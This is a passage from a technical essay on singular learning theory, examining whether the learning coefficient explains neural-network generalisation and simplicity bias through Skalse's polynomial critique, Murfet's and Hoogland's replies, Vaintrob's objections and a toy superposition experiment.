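In *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, Hoogland (2023), like Murfet, sets aside the symmetries that every parameter setting shares. A network that gains further symmetries during training uses fewer effective parameters, and Hoogland argues that this is why it generalises. He equates simplicity with having fewer effective parameters, so degenerate solutions are simple almost by definition. He discusses ten possible objections to the theory, but none concerns the link between degeneracy and simplicity. His greatest doubt is whether results about Bayesian inference apply to gradient descent.

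Liam Carroll, who wrote introductory posts on the theory, says that neural networks obey Occam's razor, meaning that the posterior concentrates on degenerate settings when they are accurate enough. Ordinary regression can also represent simple functions, by setting some coefficients to zero, but its posterior has no special tendency to concentrate there. Carroll expects λ and program length to be reasonably well correlated in practice. His example is a small network whose posterior puts more probability on a solution with one working neuron than on a solution with two. He says he does not know enough about program length to say much more.

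Skalse agrees that a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks, but objects that deriving this requires facts about neural networks that singular learning theory does not include.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel tries to supply such a fact in *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*. A layered network computes a composition of functions, one for each layer. Write N(g) for the number of settings of a layer that make it compute g. The number of settings of the whole network that compute f is then

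N(f) = sum of N(f₁) × N(f₂) × … × N(f_l),

where the sum runs over every way of writing f as a composition of l layer functions. If we draw the weights uniformly at random, functions that we can split up in many ways therefore come up more often.

The matrix example illustrates this if we measure the dimension of each family of decompositions instead of counting them. At hidden width 10, the ways of writing the zero matrix as BA form a 125-dimensional family, while those for an invertible matrix form a 100-dimensional one. At hidden width 20, both families have 300 dimensions. So the number of ways to decompose a function depends on the architecture as well as the function, and we would still need an argument that functions with many decompositions are simple in some other sense.

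### Deep learning as program synthesis

Furman's *Deep learning as program synthesis* (January 2026) starts from the hypothesis that deep learning searches for simple programs, and discusses degeneracy only at the end. He uses "program" to mean a solution composed of simple pieces, each of which acts on only a few inputs. Without this limit, a piece could take every input at once and might just be a lookup table.

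The ideal version of such a search is Solomonoff induction, in which a Bayesian learner gives each program a prior probability that falls with its length. No computer can run it exactly, and even approximating it takes exponential time. Furman suggests that training by gradient descent reaches similar solutions in a completely different way.

Apart from modular addition, Furman's main evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier that Chris Olah and colleagues analysed in 2020. One of its neurons responds to dog heads, and its strongest inputs come from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also uses the same edge detectors to recognise wheels, faces and buildings. Furman adds indirect evidence, such as the fact that different networks develop similar internal representations when they learn from the same data. He also points out that a preference for short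 programs would explain why networks memorise random labels, which have no short program to find.

He does not think this evidence proves the hypothesis. It shows that networks can learn algorithms built from parts, but not that they always do, or that they are consistently biased towards simplicity. Clean results like those for modular addition are rare. He too credits weight decay in that example, and he is unsure how far this explanation extends.

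Furman describes two problems that a formal version would have to solve. One is to say what a program is when the weights vary continuously. Suppose one setting of the weights runs a program with an extra subroutine, and another runs the program without it. As we move smoothly from the first setting to the second, the network's behaviour changes gradually, so there is no obvious point at which the subroutine disappears. Looking only at the function the network computes would not help, since different programs can compute the same function. Furman says the hypothesis needs a geometric notion of a space of programs, which does not yet exist. He sees dead neurons as a clue to how one might work. A network with dead neurons behaves like a smaller network, so a path through the space of weights can add or remove a part.

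The other problem is explaining how training finds simple programs. The loss has no term for program length, and gradient descent uses only local information. Furman expects the explanation to come mostly from the parameter-function map. Programs that share parts might be close together in the space of weights, with simpler programs on the way to more complex ones, so that training could build a program piece by piece. He calls this idea speculative and imprecise.

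A reader asked Furman whether simplicity is the same as robustness to changes in the weights. He replied that this is basically right, because many settings of the weights implement a solution that does not need fine-tuning, and that λ measures this robustness. If simplicity means robustness, degenerate solutions are simple by definition, but it remains to be shown that they are also short programs. Mathematicians have begun to look for such a link in a toy model based on Turing machines.

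## Does what counts as simple depend on the architecture?

Among the linear networks, a low λ went with a low rank at hidden width 10 but not at width 20. Joar Skalse had already raised a more general objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* in November 2023. Watanabe's theorems hold for every parameterisation that meets their conditions, and in some parameterisations a low λ goes with complicated functions, so the theorems alone cannot explain a bias towards simple functions.

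Skalse argues that a learner's generalisation depends on its inductive bias, which for a Bayesian learner comes from its prior and its parameter-function map. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both, so in his view it cannot explain generalisation. The λ/n result means that a learner predicts well relative to its implicit prior, but we would need a separate reason to think that this prior suits real problems. He also objects that the theory relies on unlimited data, and offers his own explanation based on the parameter-function map.

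### A polynomial with fifteen parameters

Skalse's example is a Bayesian learner that fits polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The learner is trained on one data point, x = 1 and y = 1. The constant function 1 fits it, and so do x, x², x³ and x⁴. The constant is intuitively the best guess. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged, and that the learner will therefore be biased towards complicated solutions. He expects the same bias with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points.

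A commenter doubted the example, expecting a constant function to have by far the lowest λ because any one of the other fourteen parameters can vary without changing it. Skalse agreed that he had put the parameters the wrong way round, and *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* now reverses them, so that θ₁ multiplies x⁴ and the constant term is the product of five parameters.

We can check both versions with the volume law. The calculation below does not come from the discussion. It assumes normally distributed noise, which makes the excess loss proportional to the squared error.

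With a single data point at x = 1, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients. Near any solution, we can slightly change the fourteen parameters other than θ₁, then adjust θ₁ to bring the sum back to 1. The solutions therefore form a smooth fourteen-dimensional surface, and the loss grows as the square of the distance from it. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 at every solution, whichever function it computes, so λ does not favour one function over another.

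We need at least five different inputs to distinguish all polynomials of degree four. The loss then behaves like the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their learning coefficients add. A coefficient that should be 0 is correct whenever any of its factors is 0, as in the cross-shaped example (ab)². If it has k factors, then λ = 1/2 and m = k. If a coefficient should be 1, none of its factors can be 0, so its solutions form a smooth surface, with λ = 1/2 and m = 1.

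The table shows the result for the original version.

| Term | Number of parameters | λ and m if the truth is 1 | λ and m if the truth is x⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1/2, 1 | 1/2, 1 |
| x | 2 | 1/2, 2 | 1/2, 2 |
| x² | 3 | 1/2, 3 | 1/2, 3 |
| x³ | 4 | 1/2, 4 | 1/2, 4 |
| x⁴ | 5 | 1/2, 5 | 1/2, 1 |
| Whole model | 15 | 5/2, 11 | 5/2, 7 |

When we combine terms, their values of m − 1 add, which gives 11 and 7 in the last row. Both functions have λ = 5/2, and the constant has the advantage because its multiplicity is higher. In the reversed version, λ is still 5/2 for both, but the multiplicities swap, so x⁴ has the advantage.

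Skalse's claim about λ is therefore wrong in both versions. The commenter's claim is wrong too, because when all fourteen parameters are 0, any one of them can vary alone, but at most ten can vary at once. The solutions for x⁴ also have ten free dimensions.

The difference in multiplicity can still matter. Suppose every parameter is uniform between −2 and 2, and we measure how much of the prior has all five coefficients within 0.01 of their targets. In the original version, the constant 1 gets about 51 times as much prior mass as x⁴, and about 251 times as much if we tighten the tolerance to 0.0001. In the reversed version, x⁴ has the same advantage over the constant. The reversed learner therefore does have the bias Skalse wanted to illustrate, but that bias comes from m and the prior mass, not from λ.

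### A repaired example

A smaller model makes Skalse's point with λ itself:

f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x⁴

If the true function is x⁴, a and b must both be 0, and the loss behaves like a² + b⁶. The a² term contributes 1/2 to λ and the b⁶ term contributes 1/6, for a total of 2/3. If the true function is zero, b must be −1. Near b = −1, 1 + b³ is about 3(b + 1), so the loss is an ordinary quadratic and λ is 1, which is higher than for x⁴ even though the zero function is simpler.

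Apart from limits on the size of the coefficients, the three models below can express exactly the same functions.

| Model | λ if the truth is 0 | λ if the truth is x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| a + bx⁴ | 1 | 1 |
| a + b³x⁴ | 2/3 | 1 |
| a + (1 + b³)x⁴ | 1 | 2/3 |

All three satisfy the conditions of Watanabe's theorems. Replacing b with b³ changes λ because this change of coordinates is not smooth in both directions. Its inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at 0. We can put the most degenerate setting at any coefficient by choosing the number we add to b³.

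The effect on a learner with little data is large. Suppose a and b are uniform between −2 and 2, and the learner has only one data point, x = 0, y = 0. The zero function and x⁴ both fit it. In the model with 1 + b³, the coefficient of x⁴ is within 0.001 of 1 for 5% of the values of b, but within 0.001 of 0 for only 0.017%. The learner therefore favours functions close to x⁴ over functions close to zero by 300 to 1.

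This model has no redundant parts, since every function it can express has exactly one parameter setting. It is degenerate at x⁴ only because small changes in b hardly affect b³ when b is near 0. So although spare neurons make a setting more degenerate, a highly degenerate setting does not in general imply that part of the model is unused.

The repaired example is artificial, like Skalse's polynomial, which he called cherry-picked and pathological in the discussion. The examples show that the theorems alone do not imply a preference for simplicity, but they are not evidence that neural networks lack that preference.

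### Murfet's reply

Murfet did not work out which function had the lower λ in Skalse's polynomial. He readily accepted that some model gives the zero function a higher λ than it gives x², because he doesn't think λ is meant to measure the complexity of a function in itself. He thinks it measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter setting within a particular model. Kolmogorov complexity is the information needed to specify a program from scratch. He expects the two to be related but not the same.

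In the repaired example, the learner has to specify b more precisely each time we halve the tolerated loss. Counting the bits for both a and b, each halving takes about 2/3 of an extra bit near x⁴ and 1 extra bit near the zero function. The zero function therefore needs more extra bits per halving in this model, even though it is simpler to describe.

Murfet also warned against thinking of a low λ as a large region of low loss. The size of the region affects only the constant term in the free energy. For example, two models might each have one parameter w between −1 and 1, with loss w²/100,000,000 in the first and w⁴ in the second. The first model's loss never exceeds one hundred-millionth, while only 1% of the settings in the second model have a loss that low. But λ is 1/2 in the first model and 1/4 in the second, because λ measures how quickly the share of settings with loss below a threshold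 shrinks as the threshold approaches zero. The second model has the larger share only when the threshold is below 10⁻¹⁶. A broad flat region can therefore have a high λ.

Murfet largely conceded Skalse's main point. He wrote that an explanation of why neural networks in particular generalise well must include some substantial fact about them. At the time, he said, the theory had only a few such facts: the values of λ for tanh networks and some bounds for shallow ReLU networks, with Aoyagi's results for deep linear networks forthcoming. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better.

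Murfet nonetheless thinks the theory reduces the problem to a more definite one. If we draw a single setting from the posterior, instead of averaging the predictions of all of them, its expected loss on new data is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is the lowest achievable loss and ν, called the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the settings in the posterior disagree about the examples. Explaining why networks generalise on natural data then becomes a matter of explaining why L₀, λ and ν are low there. Skalse accepted that this is a real reduction but expected more progress from studying the parameter-function map directly. The formula holds for the polynomial learners too, so whatever distinguishes neural networks has to be found in the values of these three quantities.

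Murfet also defended the statement that neural networks obey Occam's razor, arguing that the free energy formula is a version of the razor. Skalse asked whether his polynomial would then obey it too. In that sense it would, so we learn little from the statement about simplicity as people ordinarily understand it. Murfet had met people who believed that the theory had already explained why neural networks generalise, and he called Skalse's criticism of how it had been presented fair. He now saw the theory's main value in understanding sudden changes during training and the structures that emerge from them.

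### Does the theory ignore the map?

Patrick Forré (spelled "Foré" in the discussion), a professor at the University of Amsterdam, could not tell whether Skalse was objecting that the theory ignores the map from parameters to distributions or that it takes the map into account in a complicated way. The theory does take the map into account, because λ depends on it as well as on the true distribution and the prior. Skalse's polynomial behaves strangely because λ reflects its strange parameterisation.

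The two positions are compatible. The same theorem applies to all three small models, yet their values of λ differ because their maps differ. We can use the theorem to work out what follows from a given λ, but we have to calculate or measure λ separately for each map. Skalse's third premise is too strong as he wrote it, since λ carries information about the map. But his conclusion requires only the weaker premise that theorems that hold for every map cannot show which functions a particular map favours.

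The prior matters less than Foré's list suggests, because λ is the same for every prior that meets Watanabe's conditions. In the model with 1 + b³, a prior density proportional to b² would cancel the advantage of x⁴ and raise its λ to 1. But Watanabe's conditions rule out this prior because its density is 0 at the optimal setting.

Foré also defended the λ/n result as a satisfying account of Bayesian generalisation. It describes the average case, and it depends on the data and the parameterisation as well as the collection of functions. He suggested that Skalse's real complaint was that deep learning researchers want to know something else, such as how networks trained by gradient descent behave on finite samples.

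Another participant asked why this should count against singular learning theory. If networks learn functions with a low λ rather than functions with short programs, the participant argued, then singular learning theory is simply the better theory of deep learning. Skalse answered that a function has a λ only relative to a given architecture, and that networks do typically learn functions with short programs. The participant could still be right about which solutions networks reach. But to make predictions from this idea, we would first have to work out λ for the competing solutions in the given architecture, and we could not infer those values from how simple the functions look.

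### Hoogland's comparison with universal computers

Hoogland replied that Kolmogorov complexity has the same defect. It depends on the choice of universal computer (one that can imitate any other), yet people still find it useful. In Hoogland's comparison, the architecture corresponds to the computer.

For universal computers, an invariance theorem limits how much an object's simplicity depends on the choice of computer. Suppose a 10,000-bit interpreter lets computer U run any program written for computer V. Then an object's shortest program on U is at most 10,000 bits longer than its shortest program on V. If an interpreter of the same length works in the other direction, switching computers changes the difference in length between two objects' shortest programs by at most 20,000 bits. So an object that needs 50,000 bits more than another on U also needs more on V.

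The theorem doesn't settle which of two functions is simpler when their programs differ by only a few bits. The programs for the zero function and x⁴ are that close, so a suitably contrived universal computer would make x⁴ the simpler one. To this extent Hoogland is right, and the toy examples would be as much a problem for Kolmogorov complexity as for λ.

But no comparable theorem is known for architectures, and none can hold for parameterisations in general. We can see this by extending the small models to polynomials with k coefficients. In one model, every coefficient is the cube of its own parameter, and in the other it is 1 plus that cube. If the true polynomial is zero, λ is k/6 in the first model and k/2 in the second. If every coefficient of the true polynomial is 1, these values are swapped. The difference in λ therefore grows without limit as k increases, although both models can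 express the same polynomials.

Hoogland conjectured that the values of λ in two classes of model might agree up to a constant after some increasing transformation. Skalse pointed out that this is trivially true if the constant may depend on the classes, because λ has a maximum and a minimum within each class. A version in which the constant is independent of size fails, because an increasing transformation preserves order and the two polynomial models rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders. Any useful theorem would have to apply to a narrower group of architectures.

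A limited result holds when one architecture contains another. If fixing p weights of a large network turns it into a smaller one, the large network's λ for a given target is at most p/2 higher than the small network's, because each fixed weight adds at most 1/2. For the tanh network with four neurons and a three-neuron source, fixing one outgoing weight at zero gives a bound of 3.5, and the true value is 3.25. Fixing a thousand weights would put the bound 500 above the small network's λ. The fixed weights correspond to the interpreter, but the penalty they add grows with the amount of data, because λ is multiplied by log n.

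### Networks as programming languages

In *From SLT to AIT* (2025), Lucius Bushnaq tries to connect networks and universal computers more directly. AIT is algorithmic information theory, the study of program length. He starts with a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all the programs of a fixed length, each with the same prior probability. The computer that runs them has limited time and memory.

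Such a learner prefers short programs even though its prior is uniform. If the fixed length is 1,000 bits and a program needs only 100, the other 900 can take any values. There are then 2^900 ways to write that program, compared with 2^800 for a program that needs 200 bits. The unused bits resemble the free weights of a network.

Bushnaq shows that this learner's total expected error is at most the error of any program within its limits plus the length of that program in bits. If we switch to another universal computer, the bound rises only by the length of an interpreter, provided the new computer has enough extra time and memory. So a form of the invariance theorem still holds when computing power is limited.

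For neural networks he proves a similar bound. Choose any setting of the weights and a tolerance ε. A Bayesian learner with a uniform prior over the weights has a total expected error no greater than the sum of

- the total error of the chosen setting,
- ε for each example, and
- the number of bits needed to pick out, from the whole prior, the settings whose predictions match the chosen one to within ε on every possible input.

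If one setting in a million matches that closely, the last item is about 20 bits, or 0.02 bits per example over a thousand examples. Unlike the λ/n result, the bound holds for any number of examples and doesn't assume that they are independent draws from one distribution. But it requires predictions to match on every input that might occur, whereas λ requires only a small average difference on the data distribution.

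This bound does not provide the missing invariance theorem. Bushnaq's definition of a neural network covers any function with adjustable parameters, so the bound applies to polynomials too, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs. He states two conjectures to connect the two kinds of learner.

One conjecture is that a universal computer with enough time and memory predicts as well as any network architecture, apart from a fixed penalty for describing the architecture. Bushnaq guesses that something like this is true, since a computer can simulate a network to any desired precision. If so, a function that takes up a large share of an architecture's prior has a fairly short program, provided the architecture is easy to describe. The polynomial examples are consistent with this. To make a polynomial with 100 random coefficients the most degenerate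 one, we would have to write those coefficients into the map, and the map would no longer have a short description.

The other conjecture, in the opposite direction, is that an architecture predicts as well as any program on a universal computer, apart from a fixed overhead for building that computer out of weights. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for architectures in general, because many cannot imitate a universal computer. A commenter on Skalse's post gave the related example of a simple function that uses a loop, which can be hard to express in a network that passes its input through a fixed series of layers. Recurrent networks, which feed their output back in, can imitate a computer with limited time and memory, and so can transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq at first expected this ability to be enough for the conjecture to hold, but he could not complete a proof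 for transformers and thinks some further property may be needed.

If only the first conjecture is true, an architecture's most favoured functions are simple, but it may give very little prior mass to many other simple functions. It would prefer short programs in general only if the second conjecture were also true. Even if both are true, they concern total prediction error and volumes at a chosen tolerance. Bushnaq leaves open whether those volumes shrink at a steady rate, as they do in the definition of λ, and whether sampling could estimate that rate in real networks.

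### Changing the architecture

Hoogland also suggested that neural networks might form universality classes, an idea from physics. Very different materials can behave the same way near a phase transition, because only features such as symmetry matter there, not the details of their atoms. Physicists say that such materials belong to one universality class. If neural networks form such classes, most details of the parameter-function map will be irrelevant, and the networks' symmetries might be enough to predict what they learn.

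He considers Skalse's polynomial unrepresentative because its symmetries are the same everywhere (we can always double θ₂ and halve θ₃), unlike the cancelling bends of a ReLU network. But the polynomial has extra freedom where a product of its parameters equals 0, because the product is more degenerate there, and this is why its multiplicities differ. The model with 1 + b³ has no symmetry that leaves the function unchanged, yet its λ varies. So symmetries alone do not determine λ in every model, though they might account for most of its variation in neural networks.

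Skalse answered that architectures differ noticeably in how they generalise. He compared fully connected networks with convolutional ones, which apply the same small filter across a whole image, and he also compared recurrent networks with transformers. In each case the difference comes from the parameter-function map.

Damien Teney and colleagues studied such differences in *Neural Redshift* (2024) by looking at the functions that networks compute with random weights. They measured complexity by the frequencies in a function, by the order of the polynomials needed to represent it, and by how well its table of inputs and outputs compresses. Many common architectures favoured simple functions on these measures, but this bias depended on components such as ReLUs, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation (which rescales the activity within a layer).

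ReLU networks kept their simplicity bias at any depth and any size of weights. With other activation functions, changing the size of the weights changed the bias, and building a network from waves of different frequencies removed it. Transformers with random weights also produced sequences of low complexity, though how low depended on the architecture.

The special position of ReLUs partly supports Hoogland's emphasis on symmetry. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant term by ten makes its output ten times larger but doesn't change the output's shape. The same change turns the gentle slope of a tanh neuron into a steep step. This may be why larger weights make the functions of other networks more complex, but not those of ReLU networks.

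A weaker bias towards simplicity is sometimes better. *Neural Redshift* treats modular arithmetic as a complex function, which a network can learn more easily when this bias is weaker. Yet in the literature on singular learning theory, modular addition is the standard example of a simple algorithm. It has a short description in terms of angles on a circle, but its output repeatedly jumps from the highest value back to zero, so it counts as complex under measures based on frequency or polynomial order. Matching an architecture's preferred complexity to the target helped generalisation but did not ensure it. Plots of random networks with two inputs also showed differences between architectures that no single complexity score captured.

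These experiments support Skalse's claim that the map matters, but they do not test whether λ tracks simplicity. Teney and colleagues used random weights to measure how much prior mass an architecture gives to different functions, but did not compare that with λ. The clearest evidence that algorithms depend on architecture is still the Clock and the Pizza, two algorithms that Zhong and colleagues found in transformers with different kinds of attention. The task was the same, so a ranking of algorithms by simplicity that ignored the architecture could not have predicted both results.

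## Does a theorem about unlimited data explain learning from limited data?

Skalse's other main objection, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, is that any reasonable learner generalises when data are unlimited, so a theorem about that limit does not explain how neural networks generalise from limited data. Inductive bias matters only while some functions that fit the data still generalise badly.

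He cites a classical theorem about learners that answer yes-or-no questions by choosing the function with the lowest training error from a collection. The collection's VC dimension, v, is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Whatever the source of the data, a learner given about v/ε² examples, ignoring constants, will probably come within ε of the lowest error that any function in the collection achieves.

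The theorem is little help with realistic amounts of data. Zhang and colleagues' image classifier could fit random labels on 50,000 images, which suggests that a yes-or-no version would have a VC dimension of at least 50,000. The theorem would then require about 20 million images to guarantee an error within 5 percentage points of the lowest. A commenter objected that such bounds are far looser than what we see in practice. Skalse replied that he considers classical theory adequate only when there is enough data to outweigh the inductive bias.

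Watanabe's λ/n result is more informative than this because it gives the size of the error for a particular source of data instead of a worst case. If λ is 500, the expected excess loss after 50,000 examples is about 0.01. But that figure is reliable only if 50,000 examples are enough for the formula to be accurate, and the theorem does not specify how many are needed.

### The constant term

The free energy formula leaves out constant-order terms. Suppose regions A and B have the same loss and A's λ is lower by 5, but B has more prior volume, so the constant terms favour B by a factor of e^100. The log odds for A are then 5 log n − 100.

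| Examples (n) | Advantage from λ, 5 log n | Log odds for A |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | −65 |
| 50,000 | 54 | −46 |
| 1 million | 69 | −31 |
| 485 million | 100 | 0 |
| 10 billion | 115 | +15 |

With 50,000 examples, the odds against A, the more degenerate region, are still about 10^20 to 1. The number of examples needed to even the odds is also very sensitive to the constant. If the factor were e^200, it would take more than 10^17 examples.

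Constants matter much less when the regions differ in loss, because the advantage from accuracy grows in proportion to n. In the earlier comparison, they hardly changed the value of n at which the accurate region overtook the degenerate one. When the losses are equal, the constants are offset only by a term that grows as log n. The argument about simplicity depends on this equal-loss case, since an inductive bias is a preference among solutions that fit equally well.

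A factor of e^100 is not extreme for a large network. If each of a million weights has 0.01% more room in B than in A, the combined factor is 1.0001^1,000,000, or about e^100. But the gap in λ can also grow with the size of the network. If it were 50 instead of 5, A would overtake B after about seven examples, though the formula could hardly be accurate with so few. The number of examples A needs to overtake B depends on the ratio of the factor's logarithm (here 100) to the gap in λ, and the theorem doesn't give that ratio.

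This example fits Murfet's reply to Skalse that λ is a "microscopic" measure of the bits needed to refine a setting, not the size of a region. Finding A initially takes 144 more bits than finding B, but refining A then takes 5 fewer bits than refining B each time we halve the tolerated loss. It takes about 29 halvings to make up for the extra 144 bits, which again gives roughly 485 million examples.

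Murfet is right about what λ measures, but the difficulty remains because the posterior depends on how much information it takes to locate a region, as well as how much it takes to refine a setting within it. The information needed to locate a region may determine which region the posterior favors for any dataset we could collect.

In one natural case, only the constant term matters. Suppose the labels contain no noise, and the learner accepts any setting of the weights that gives the right answer on every training example. A small enough change in the weights usually leaves all those answers unchanged, so the settings for each function fill a solid region. The share of settings with no mistakes does not shrink as we tighten the tolerance. In terms of the volume law, every function that fits has λ = 0, and the odds depend only on prior mass. Watanabe's theorems don't cover this learner, because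 the number of mistakes jumps as the weights change and is therefore not analytic.

Skalse also doubts that the most singular points dominate the posterior when data are limited. His example uses a loss that is not analytic, but the analytic loss (ab)² shows how slowly this dominance can emerge. Its optimal settings form a cross, and the theory predicts that nearly optimal settings gather at the centre, where the multiplicity is higher. The central square in which a and b are both within 0.1 of zero covers 1% of the whole area. It contains 42% of the nearly optimal settings at a tolerance of one millionth and 69% at one trillionth. Reaching 90% would require a tolerance of about 10^−39, which corresponds to about 10^39 examples.

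### Exact and approximate degeneracy

Dmitry Vaintrob raises a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He likes the theory, and with Nina Panickssery he has used estimates of λ to compare networks that memorise modular addition with networks that generalise. He accepts that the theory's predictions are correct for any fixed network with enough data, but he compares the theory to the harmonic oscillator in physics, an idealised spring that describes many systems near equilibrium but not every system in every state.

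He doubts that real networks are in the range where the theory applies. The theorems hold the number of parameters fixed while the number of data points, n, goes to infinity, but real networks have very many parameters. The errors at finite n could therefore be enormous, perhaps exponentially large in something like the number of parameters.

The theorems also use the exact population loss. Researchers usually work out the degeneracy of an idealised solution that the network matches only approximately, as when sigmoid units approximate a polynomial. Almost any small error in the approximation destroys the extra degeneracy. The symmetries of the architecture survive, since they hold for every target, but Vaintrob considers their effect small compared with the degeneracy that researchers measure.

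We can see the effect of a small error by adding a quadratic term to the loss w⁴:

K = w⁴ + δw²

When δ = 0, λ is 1/4. For any positive δ, however small, the quadratic term dominates close enough to zero, so λ is 1/2, as in a regular model with one parameter. The two terms both equal δ² when w² = δ, so the behaviour changes at a tolerance of around δ², or about 1/δ² examples.

For δ = 0.01, that is 10,000 examples. The table gives the exponent we would infer from how fast V(ε) shrinks at ε = 1/n.

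| Examples (n) | Apparent λ |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.495 |

With far fewer than 10,000 examples, this model learns almost as if λ were 1/4, although the exact value is 1/2. Vaintrob is therefore right that the exact λ can be the wrong number to use. But the example also helps defenders of the theory, because the degeneracy of the idealised loss w⁴ does describe learning over a wide range of sample sizes, and an estimate made at the right scale would detect it. A participant in the discussion of Skalse's post expected this to be usual, with realistic networks having enough data to show approximate singularities.

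The theory can predict this only if n is large enough for the idealised formula to be accurate and small enough for the error in the idealisation not to matter. Vaintrob warns that in the worst case the formula might need a number of examples exponential in some power of the number of parameters. If it needed e^100 examples, for instance, δ would have to be below e^−50. He adds that such worst cases often do not arise in practice, so the warning shows only that we should not assume the theory applies.

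With many parameters, there may be no range of n over which the apparent λ is steady. For example, suppose a model has a thousand parameters, each with its own loss of the form w⁴ + δw², and the values of δ are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to one millionth. As n grows, the quadratic term comes to dominate for one parameter after another. The apparent λ is about 333 at 10,000 examples and 417 at 100 million, and it approaches its exact value of 500 only at around a trillion, so no single idealised loss describes the whole process.

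### Modular addition in a wide network

Vaintrob gives two cases where he thinks the theory fails even as a first approximation. One is modular addition in a two-layer network trained to reduce squared error. The analysis he describes matches that of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). They use mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces the interactions among many parts with an average effect on each part. In a wide network, we can then treat each neuron's weights as a separate draw from one distribution that depends on the data.

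Which weights are most probable under the distribution depends on the noise level σ². When σ² is high, the most probable weights lie around zero, as they would in a very wide network that learns no features. As σ² falls, the network enters a mixed phase, in which weights suited to the target also have noticeable probability. When σ² falls further, the weights around zero become exponentially unlikely. Over one small interval of σ², the network's error shrinks by 30%, which the three physicists interpret as a form of grokking. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes the change as a switch from a memorising solution to a generalising one.

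Watanabe's formula derives the leading complexity term from the exponents at the most degenerate optimal settings. In the mean-field account, according to Vaintrob, no such setting determines the free energy. To a first approximation, each neuron's weights are a random draw from the distribution, and the outputs are roughly correct because the errors of many neurons average out. Each neuron contributes about the same amount to the free energy, given by an integral over the distribution. Unlike Watanabe's λ, which must be a rational number, this integral is generally not rational.

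We could not determine by measurement whether a number is rational, so the difference matters only as a sign that the penalty has another source. The two accounts do not contradict each other mathematically. Vaintrob says that the mean-field prediction holds, under some idealisation, while the number of examples n is smaller than some exponential in the number of neurons. If that limit were 2^H for H neurons, a network with 200 neurons would need about 10^60 examples to leave the mean-field range, but addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 different questions.

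Vaintrob says that experiments confirm the mean-field predictions, but he notes that mean-field theory is itself an approximation. It suits wide two-layer networks, and the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analyzed has a different architecture, so we cannot assume that its free energy has the same source. Modular addition is still an awkward case for defenders of singular learning theory, because it is their standard example.

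### Matrices with no gap

Vaintrob's other case is the two-matrix linear network, whose λ can depend on the rank of the target. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

Vaintrob explains that the theory applies to a target of low rank only if some singular values are exactly zero and the others are clearly larger than zero. The number of examples must be much greater than 1/s², where s is the smallest non-zero singular value. Otherwise the learner cannot yet distinguish s from zero.

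The weight matrices of real networks do not have such a gap. According to Vaintrob, most of their singular values roughly follow a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. For α = 0.5 and a largest value of 1, the 100th value is 0.1, the 101st is 0.0995 and the 1,000th is 0.032. If we approximated this matrix with one of rank 100, we would treat 0.1 as clearly different from zero and 0.0995 as zero.

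By the 1/s² criterion, the learner needs many more than 100 examples to detect the 100th value, and many more than 200 to detect the 200th. It can therefore detect more and more directions as the amount of data grows, and the complexity penalty rises faster than a fixed multiple of log n. Once the learner can detect every direction, the theorem applies to a target of full rank, so low rank can't explain any simplicity.

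Vaintrob compared the exact Bayesian free energy with the prediction for a simplified matrix whose smaller singular values are all set to zero. He reports that the prediction fails completely, with even the power law wrong. He thinks this matters beyond linear networks because of LoRA, a technique in which engineers typically add a trainable product of two smaller matrices to a network's existing weight matrix. He models part of this learning as approximating a matrix by such a product.

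He only outlines the calculation, and he mentions two grounds on which a defender might reject the conclusion. The part of the matrix that does not follow the power law might matter most, or matrix factorisation might be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general. The case tests only one way of applying the theory, replacing a target with a nearby one of lower rank, so it does not show that every idealisation will fail.

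Vaintrob thinks estimates of λ measure a real property of the learner, which physicists would call a heat capacity, and that this property makes sense whether or not any singularity controls it. He does not want researchers to stop estimating λ, but he objects to treating a successful measurement as confirmation of Watanabe's formula. He still hopes that singularities will prove important for some smaller set of variables that describe a network better than its individual weights do.

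### Pentagons and hexagons

Murfet accepts that the theory's reliance on the limit of infinite data raises one of its main open questions. He thinks experiments have to settle whether the formula holds at realistic sample sizes, and he said he was pleasantly surprised by how well it works with relatively few examples. He cited an experiment from *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023).

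Their network takes six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, compresses them to two, and outputs an estimate of the original six. Each input has its own arrow in a plane and a constant term called a bias, which gives 18 parameters. Good solutions arrange the arrows as regular polygons. With a pentagon, the network represents five inputs and leaves out the sixth. With a hexagon, it represents all six, but the arrows are closer together, so they interfere more.

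The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.04819 compared with 0.06874. The pentagon has the lower λ, 7 compared with 8.5, because the arrow and bias of the ignored input can vary freely. Chen and colleagues estimated the difference in constant terms from the prior, which favours small weights and therefore favours the pentagon by 2.75. The posterior should switch from pentagons to hexagons when

0.02055n = 1.5 log n + 2.75

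which gives n = 601.

They then drew settings from the posterior at different sample sizes, with ten datasets per size, and classified each setting by the number of corners its arrows formed. The switch occurred between 600 and 700 examples.

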